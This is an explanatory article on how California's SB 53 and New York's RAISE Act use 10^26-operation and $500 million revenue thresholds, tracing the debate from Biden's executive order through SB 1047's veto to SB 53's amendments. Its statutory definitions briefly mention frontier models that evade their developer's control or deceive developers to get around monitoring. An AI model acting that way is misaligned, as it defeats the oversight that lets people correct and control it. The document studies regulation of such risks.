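# Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws: how California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came to cover a few large developers

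## What the California and New York laws require, and of whom

California and New York each have a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, after a summer of amendments, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an overhauled version that replaced a test of spending on computation with a revenue test. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

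The California and New York laws both work through disclosure. Developers publish how they manage risk, report serious incidents to the state, and, if they are big enough, pay fines when they break their own published rules. Neither law licenses AI models or forbids anyone to release one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview of these two laws and a later one in Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

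Most AI companies fall outside both laws because of two thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model, and $500 million in annual company revenue. Much of the argument about the laws is about these numbers. The compute threshold is a stand-in for danger, because nobody knows what a model can do before training it, but the developer knows how much computation it plans to use, and bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The revenue threshold keeps the expensive duties off companies that would struggle to pay for them.

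### Operations

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match almost word for word.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that learns from broad data, is "designed for generality of output", and can be adapted to many different tasks. A system built only to predict the shapes of proteins would probably not qualify, however much computation went into it.

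A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Both statutes call this a "quantity of computing power", but it is the total number of operations rather than the number per second. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach it.

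A *frontier developer* is a person (companies count as persons) who has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one.

Developers often estimate the total number of training operations with a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable internal numbers) and the number of tokens it trains on (words or fragments of words). The six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the roughly four more needed to work out how each parameter should change. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

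Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 96% of the threshold. If the developer stopped there, and had no other model over the line, neither law would require anything of it. But developers seldom stop there. They usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Suppose this stage takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the original run. The total is now 1.01 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model. Both statutes add to the original run "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), pointed out this consequence to its clients: later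 training can carry a model over the line even when the first run did not. (The rule of thumb is also rough enough that a developer who lands within 4% of the threshold shouldn't lean on it.)

The definition of a frontier developer also covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computation to exceed the threshold. So if the company in the example planned its reinforcement learning from the outset, it became a frontier developer on the first day of training.

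The laws are harder to apply to a company that further trains another company's model. Suppose one firm releases the 9.6 × 10^25 model for anyone to download, and a second firm adds the 5 × 10^24 operations. Under the counting rule, the result appears to be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the second firm is a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computation the person "has used", and this firm has used a twentieth of the threshold. On the plainer reading, it is not a frontier developer. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under New York's law.

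### Revenue

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Gross revenue includes all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $30 million in sales therefore counts as large if it is owned by a retailer with $2 billion in sales. An investor's revenue is not counted if the investor does not gain control, however much it invests. Neither statute defines control, which could matter for AI companies with unusual ownership.

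The preceding-year rule delays when a growing company counts as a large developer. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026. It is not large at any point in 2026, even after that year's revenue passes the threshold, because the test uses 2025 revenue. It becomes large on January 1, 2027. New York's law takes effect the same day, so a company operating in both states would take on the heavier duties in both at once. Neither statute gives a newly large developer a grace period. The company then stays large until the end of 2027, even if its sales fall.

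The compute test has no such yearly reset. Someone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, and neither statute has a provision for losing that status.

California expects its thresholds to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" still refers to well-resourced companies. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can recommend changes to the thresholds, but making them requires a new law.

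### Catastrophic risk

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size: one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which a frontier model does one of the following:

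- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anybody could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

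Because the definition requires a "single incident," it excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would not meet it, although they would total $2 billion. The definition also covers only frontier models, which are those above the compute threshold. If a model trained on 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, helped someone build the same weapon, the reporting and framework rules would not treat that as a "catastrophic risk."

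A separate term, *critical safety incident*, decides what developers must report. It covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

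Only the deception item can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Theft of weights is not on the list if nobody is hurt.

### The duties

The table shows who has to do what. Duties marked "company" follow from the developer's status and cover all its operations, while those marked "model" are triggered by a particular frontier model.

| Who | Duty | Attaches to | California (from January 1, 2026) | New York (from January 1, 2027) |
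|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a basic transparency report | Model | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Model | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Every frontier developer | Tell a suitable authority of an incident that poses imminent risk of death or serious injury | Model | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
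| Every frontier developer | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Company | Yes | Yes |
| Every frontier developer | Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers | Company | Yes | No such provision |
| Large only | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Company | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Same |
| Large only | Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Model | Before or at release | Same |
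| Large only | Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Large only | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Company | Yes | Yes |
| Large only | Run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Company | Yes | No such provision |
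| Large only | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Company | No such provision | File before operating; renew at least every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
| Large only | Pay civil penalties for violations | Company | Up to $1 million each | Up to $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The basic transparency report includes only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to mention the model's dangers in the report. The report also doesn't have to disclose how much computation went into the model, which is one reason outsiders have trouble telling which developers have crossed the compute threshold.

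The most substantive requirement is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it determines whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer chooses what to commit to, but failing to comply with its framework is a violation. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

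The last row of the table matters more than it may seem to. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but both statutes attach civil penalties only to large ones. A company with $300 million in revenue that hid a critical safety incident would break the law in either state, and neither act provides a fine for it. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, noticed part of this gap in New York: the law bars smaller frontier developers from misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no means of enforcing the bar against them. (The firm's summary also describes incident reporting at one point as a duty of large developers. The statute puts it on all frontier developers, as does the account by EconoTimes, in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).)

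California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception. An employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and a court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The rules protect only "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The two states also assign oversight to different kinds of agency. In California, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal that is open to the public as well as to developers, according to the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and gave it power to write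 rules, including further reporting requirements, so developers' duties there could grow without a new statute. California's law has no comparable grant of power. EconoTimes reported that the department's new office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. New York will publish the names of the large developers that file.

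New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. California has no exemption for universities, so a Californian university that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer under the state's law, and a large frontier developer if its gross revenue passed $500 million, as a big university's easily can. New York's exemption would not cover that university either, because it applies only to institutions in New York.

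New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This is not much of a limit for a model that anyone can use over the internet. California's statute has no express territorial rule, though Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside California.

### Company duties and model duties

Much of the later dispute depends on the distinction in the table's third column. Under both statutes, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets somebody else use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A large developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff therefore owes no transparency report on that model. It must still cover the model in its framework and include any assessment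 of internal-use risk in its summaries to the state. Those company-level duties provide the state's only regular information about models that are never released to the public.

The laws require much less for a large developer's smaller models. Suppose the same developer releases a compact model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Its framework is still in force but only has to apply to its frontier models. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the compact model, and neither law would require it to report a disaster that the model caused on its own. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but New York omitted that provision.

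California's whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, but their definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models in general. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, the law protects its safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

Revenue alone does not bring a company under either law. A company with $50 billion in sales and a model trained on 9.6 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, so it owes neither state a framework, a report or a warning. The California Legislature knew it was leaving such cases out. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged there that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant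 catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. New York's findings otherwise follow California's closely but contain neither passage.

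## 2023 to mid-2025: why legislators chose training compute, and what critics proposed instead

The 10^26 threshold comes from a federal reporting rule. In *Executive Order 14110*, President Biden (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The companies had to report what they were training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming, where testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. They didn't need permission to train or release a model.

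The order defined a dual-use model mainly by what it could do. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well (or be easy to modify so that it would) at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon. A company can't tell before training whether its model will fit that description, so Biden told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, the order would cover models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order gives no reason for either number. It also required owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report them. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in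 eleven and a half days.

The threshold that now defines a frontier developer in California and New York was therefore a placeholder, and it triggered only reporting requirements. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but California legislators had already borrowed the threshold by then.

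### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In July, the law firm Foley (2024) told its clients that the bill's threshold mirrored the one in Biden's executive order. The bill's duties were much heavier than the order's. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm and required a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

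The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began;
- a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that cost more than $10 million.

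The dollar conditions were a later addition. Critics had complained that computation would keep getting cheaper until the bill covered far more than the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recount. It's easy to work out what the $100 million condition would have done. Write C for the number of training operations and p for the price of one operation in dollars. A new model was covered only if C exceeded 10^26 and p × C exceeded 10^8, which comes to:

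C > the larger of 10^26 and 10^8 / p

The two thresholds meet at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. At 50 cents, a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and at 10 cents it would have needed 10^27. The effective threshold would therefore have risen automatically as prices fell. This would have kept small companies out, which the bill's supporters emphasized, promising on their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new duty. But a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would also have fallen outside the law once it became cheap to train, whatever it could do.

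To keep the compute thresholds current, the drafters turned to California's Government Operations Agency, which was to reset both every year by regulation from January 1, 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which moved only with inflation. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, gives the reasons for the power to adjust the compute threshold. The most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. The committee's analysts thought it unlikely that one of them, GPT-4, could cause a critical harm, but conceivable that a better-designed model of the same size would one day be able to, in which case the threshold should be lowered. It should be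 raised if models at 10^26 turned out to be harmless, since in five years the state might be wasting its time on them while others a thousand times larger were in use. The dollar amount, however, was fixed, and the analysts noted that if a 10^26 model ever cost less than $100 million and proved dangerous, only new legislation could bring it back under the law.

They were more worried about fine-tuning. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model unless someone else fine-tuned it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made the original a covered model. OpenAI had said that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times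 as many. Someone else could therefore change a model's behavior with a tiny amount of training and leave the original developer responsible for the result. The final bill still kept the 3 × 10^25 threshold.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that size is a poor guide to danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, though he gave no example. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, and didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

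These complaints call for opposite remedies, because SB 1047 covered too little if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, and too much if it burdened harmless uses of large models. The complaint about use fits some risks better than others. It makes sense for software that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how the software is used. But a model that can guide a stranger through making a nerve agent is dangerous wherever strangers have access to it.

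Wiener responded that developers of an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Newsom had said he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and that month he asked three academics to help California develop an approach. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The case for compute as a first filter

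While the bill was moving through the Legislature, researchers were debating whether compute thresholds made sense at all. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest defense in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not that it measures danger.

The argument for using training compute starts from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between the amount of computation in training and a model's "loss", its error at tasks such as predicting the next word. More compute gives lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, because people can misuse them and because a more capable model is used more widely, so its failures matter more. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one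 before, and Heim and Koessler call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk".

They think compute's practical advantages make up for this. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to prepare, and it takes little effort to calculate. A cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It is also hard to evade, because with a given training method, using less compute to stay under the threshold produces a weaker model.

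A high compute threshold also exempts small companies without a separate rule, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 of the chips busy for a year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made the same argument from training costs, which it put at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the most compute-intensive models.

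Other measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, track a model's danger better than training compute does. But these tests are difficult and disputed, and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed two stages. Compute would determine which developers must notify the government and study their models' risks, and the results of that study would determine what precautions they must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

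The harm from an inaccurate proxy depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for rules about process, such as a duty to register a large model with the government. Registering a model that turns out to be harmless is only a small burden on the developer. This reasoning clearly supports the threshold in Biden's order. SB 1047 is a harder case because compute alone determined who had to write protocols and hire auditors. Its ban on release, however, depended on the risk of the particular model.

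However, a second stage of testing corrects only one kind of mistake. It can clear a harmless large model that the filter catches, but no one is required to test a dangerous small model that falls below the threshold, so that mistake stands until something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and leave them partly to separate rules for specialized systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supported using compute in regulation, had also warned that the problem would grow, because better hardware and software would make a given level of capability cheaper over time and so weaken many controls on compute.

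California and New York did not follow Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the large initial training run, known as pretraining. Heim and Koessler argued that later training usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of (excluding one small robotics model), and that downstream developers would repeat it too often for anyone to keep a tally. The states were probably right to count a developer's later training as well. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total and expected it to grow.

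### Hooker's case against

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. Hooker (2024) called them shortsighted and likely to fail in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere turned the essay into a short guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Her main evidence is that small models were catching up. She tracked the best scores on a public leaderboard by models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and over two years the average rose from about 39% to about 77%. Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Better data, better training methods and imitation of larger models had produced gains that used to require a larger model.

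This is weaker evidence against 10^26 than it looks. Hooker mostly compares models by parameters, while the laws count operations, and a small model trained on twenty times as many tokens uses as much compute as one twenty times its size. She also notes that no model then in use met the order's threshold, so every model she compared was below it. The leaderboard shows that a fixed level of performance takes less compute to reach every year, but not that the best small model of a given year could match the best large one. Heim and Koessler agreed that the compute needed falls, and gave this as a reason to consider lowering thresholds over time.

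Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. A legislator with a good reason for choosing 10^26 would need to know which dangerous abilities appear around that amount of training compute. Scaling laws don't provide this information, because they predict loss, and particular abilities often appear irregularly as loss falls. (Writing code is an exception, improving fairly steadily across ten orders of magnitude of compute.) Many of the published laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. The European Union had chosen 10^25 and the United States 10^26, and neither had justified its number. Heim and Koessler agreed that the right level was highly uncertain but offered no other answer.

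She also objected that nobody had specified how to count training compute. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters on each token, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the unused ones. Nor did they cover systems that chain several models together, or models that several developers train in turn. Training compute also leaves out much of what improves a model. For example, letting a model reason for longer before it answers uses computation only after training. The limited research available put the gains from such methods at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute.

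She cited the order's separate threshold for biology as one that had already been tested. The biological model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10^23 limit by a factor of six but did not appear to be much more dangerous than its predecessors. The limit also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data below half of the total.

Hooker instead proposed a threshold that changes over time. Each year regulators would rank models on an index that combined compute with tests for the particular risks they cared about, and look closely at the top 5% or 10%. Such a threshold can't become outdated, and it always covers some of the models people are using. But it gives up what Heim and Koessler valued most, which was that developers could tell before training whether a model would be covered. A model's rank would depend on everyone else's models,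 and there would be no ranking until someone had run the tests.

Heim and Koessler replied that her essay "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds were for. The criticism is partly fair, because many of her examples show that compute is a bad measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler had conceded. The two sides still disagreed about whether compute was good enough for a first look. In 2024 that was mostly a question about the future, because hardly any models were near the thresholds, so the models of 2026 provide a better test.

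In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other leading developers soon released similar models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains what regulators would lose if progress no longer came from ever-larger pretraining runs. Governments could track the enormous quantities of chips and electricity those runs needed, and could use scaling laws to roughly predict the size of the next advance.

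### The California Report

The academics responded to Newsom on June 17, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any bill, but it devotes a chapter to whom a law should cover. It sorts the possible thresholds into four kinds and gives each a precedent from another field.

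| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent | When a developer can know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, or revenue | Firms with 10 or fewer employees are exempt from some workplace injury logs | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute, or the money spent on it | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on type, need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
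| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has extra rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The last column shows what the chapter calls determination time, one of its three practical criteria. It matters because a law can't require a developer to take care over its training data if the developer learns only after release that it is covered. The other two criteria are measurability (whether people agree on how to measure something) and external verifiability (whether an outsider can check the answer). Bommasani and colleagues illustrate external verifiability with an earlier AI policy in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered. The result was widespread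 "null compliance," in which a company published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was breaking the rule or exempt.

They generally advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to shelter startups should use head count or revenue. One worried about misuse of a particular capability should use tests for that capability, and one worried about wide disruption should use the number of users.

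They agree with Heim and Koessler about compute thresholds, but with less enthusiasm. They think compute should not be used alone and that, "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they work best as an easy first screen. They find test results and real-world impact more promising in principle, but there was no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it. Public comments on their March draft were also split. Some people defended compute thresholds as necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, though everyone who raised the subject admitted that the flaws were serious.

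They are more critical of thresholds based only on characteristics of the company. DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, had built a highly influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were small by head count. Such thresholds could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted the legislature to be able to change the metric as well as the number, whichever metric it chose first. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk but also lets the regulator consider other signs, such as 10,000 registered business users. Under the Act, a scientific panel can also raise an alert about a model that falls below every numerical threshold.

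California's SB 53 follows some of this advice. It screens developers first by training compute and uses revenue only to spare smaller ones some duties, so it doesn't cover a retailer that is trying out a chatbot. But it doesn't address the DeepSeek problem, and it has no counterpart to the European panel.

### Regulating the company

Three weeks later, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, in which features of the company, rather than the model, trigger the rules. (Ball had joined the White House science office by the time the paper came out.) Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, meaning models intended to reason and adapt at something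 like a human level. They offer the wording as an illustration and say a legislature could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

Critics of compute thresholds first pointed to o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. People disagreed about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full o1 in both subjects.

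They also extend Hooker's concern about how to count compute. Developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another, and it isn't obvious whether the first model's computation should count. It also isn't obvious how to treat a run that crashes and restarts, or an experiment that achieves nothing. Their hardest example is a covered model that helps its developer discover a much more efficient design. The developer then trains a successor that is more capable but stays under the threshold. Someone has to decide whether the successor is covered, and if each state decides for itself, the same model could be regulated in one state and not in another.

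The critics' deeper objection, which better counting of compute wouldn't resolve, is that some risks come from a company's conduct or from how it combines models. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them near the threshold. Or it might combine a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a much weaker model that knows about them. A rule that assesses each model separately would miss all of these risks.

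Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Much financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole, because its products can suddenly become risky if something goes wrong inside it. They think a widely used AI system is similar, since it needs constant monitoring and depends on the company's security every day. A drug, by contrast, stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs individually.

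They also considered triggers based on dangerous capabilities, but rejected them because a company that comes under the law by finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. They think regulating uses, which is roughly what Newsom's second complaint called for, is no better. Customers can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and use-based rules spread the burden over a vast number of businesses. Under a Texas bill of 2025, they argue, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the ad.

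Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would most obviously miss a capable model from a company that doesn't spend much. Bommasani and colleagues had cited DeepSeek as an argument against company-level tests the month before. Research spending is a better test than head count, since it at least ignores companies that only dabble in AI, but a developer that built a frontier model for $200 million would still have no obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave smaller companies out deliberately, because regulators have little expertise to spare and startups need room to experiment. That is reasonable as long as the big spenders account for most of the danger, but less so the faster other companies can copy them cheaply.

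Spending is also hard to measure. Companies use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so a company near the $1 billion threshold would have some freedom in how it divided its spending between the two, and outsiders can't see the division. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording doesn't combine the spending of affiliated companies, although they say elsewhere in the paper that closely related companies might sometimes need to be treated as a group. But companies already keep accounts of their spending, and lawmakers can follow an argument about a budget more easily than one about mixture-of-experts models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a spending threshold would need changing much less often than a compute threshold.

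Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a compromise, in which a model-based trigger switches on duties that cover the whole company. The California and New York laws partly work this way, but both use a revenue test for the heaviest duties. A revenue test can give a very different result from a test of research spending. For example, a startup might raise $3 billion and spend half of it in a year on training a frontier model, before it has sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's research-spending trigger would cover that startup in full, but neither state would count it as a large frontier developer because it has no revenue.

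## July to September 2025: how SB 53 was narrowed on its way to signature

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. When Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, it was little more than a statement of intent. By the spring it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and academic researchers, and protections for AI developers' employees who reported serious dangers. The employee protections applied to companies that had trained a foundation model using computation worth at least $100 million, according to a Senate analysis on CalMatters' page for the bill, *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 had also started with a compute-cost threshold. The Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

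### July 8: coverage by compute alone

On July 8, three weeks after the California Report came out, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The next day he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that the largest AI companies would have to publish their safety protocols and report the worst incidents to the attorney general. He said this would write into law the promises the companies had already made, and called the bill "a work in progress".

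The new text dropped the compute-cost threshold and applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It set no revenue threshold, so a startup with no sales would have had the same duties as Google if it trained one such model. Wiener didn't expect this to happen often. In his statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July 16 hearing, he wrote that companies at this level were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The bill's findings also stated that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers".

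Not everyone had caught up with the change. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, attacked the bill for a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the July 8 text no longer contained. (The committee's analysts made a slip of their own, describing the threshold at one point as 10^26 operations per second.)

The compute test determined which developers the bill covered, but not which of their models. A developer with one model above 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models, however small. It could leave models it judged to pose no material catastrophic risk out of its safety protocol, but it had to publish how it chose them. Wiener said in his announcement that the bill applied only to the most advanced models, which would have been true only if developers excluded all the others.

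### July 16: a $100 million revenue test

At the July 16 hearing, Wiener accepted a second condition from the committee, that a large developer must also have had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The committee's analysts said the condition was meant to spare smaller startups. They took the amount from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made nine days earlier, and they gave no other argument for it.

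The analysts presented the amendment as a response to the California Report's warning that compute is an imperfect basis for deciding which developers to cover. It's an odd response, because revenue is an even worse guide to what a company's models can do. But the report had suggested a revenue test for legislatures that want to shelter startups, and the committee said it wanted to do that.

The revenue test completely exempted every developer that had a model above 10^26 operations but revenue of $100 million or less, because the whistleblower rules used the same definition of a large developer. An engineer at a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much would have lost the bill's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger. The committee also struck out the finding that the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers, which, if true, would have made the revenue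 test largely unnecessary.

Other amendments from the same hearing made the bill broader or stricter:

- The count of training operations now included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so more models could cross 10^26.
- A catastrophe now meant more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100.
- A developer could leave a model out of its protocol only if the model was "incapable of" posing a material catastrophic risk.
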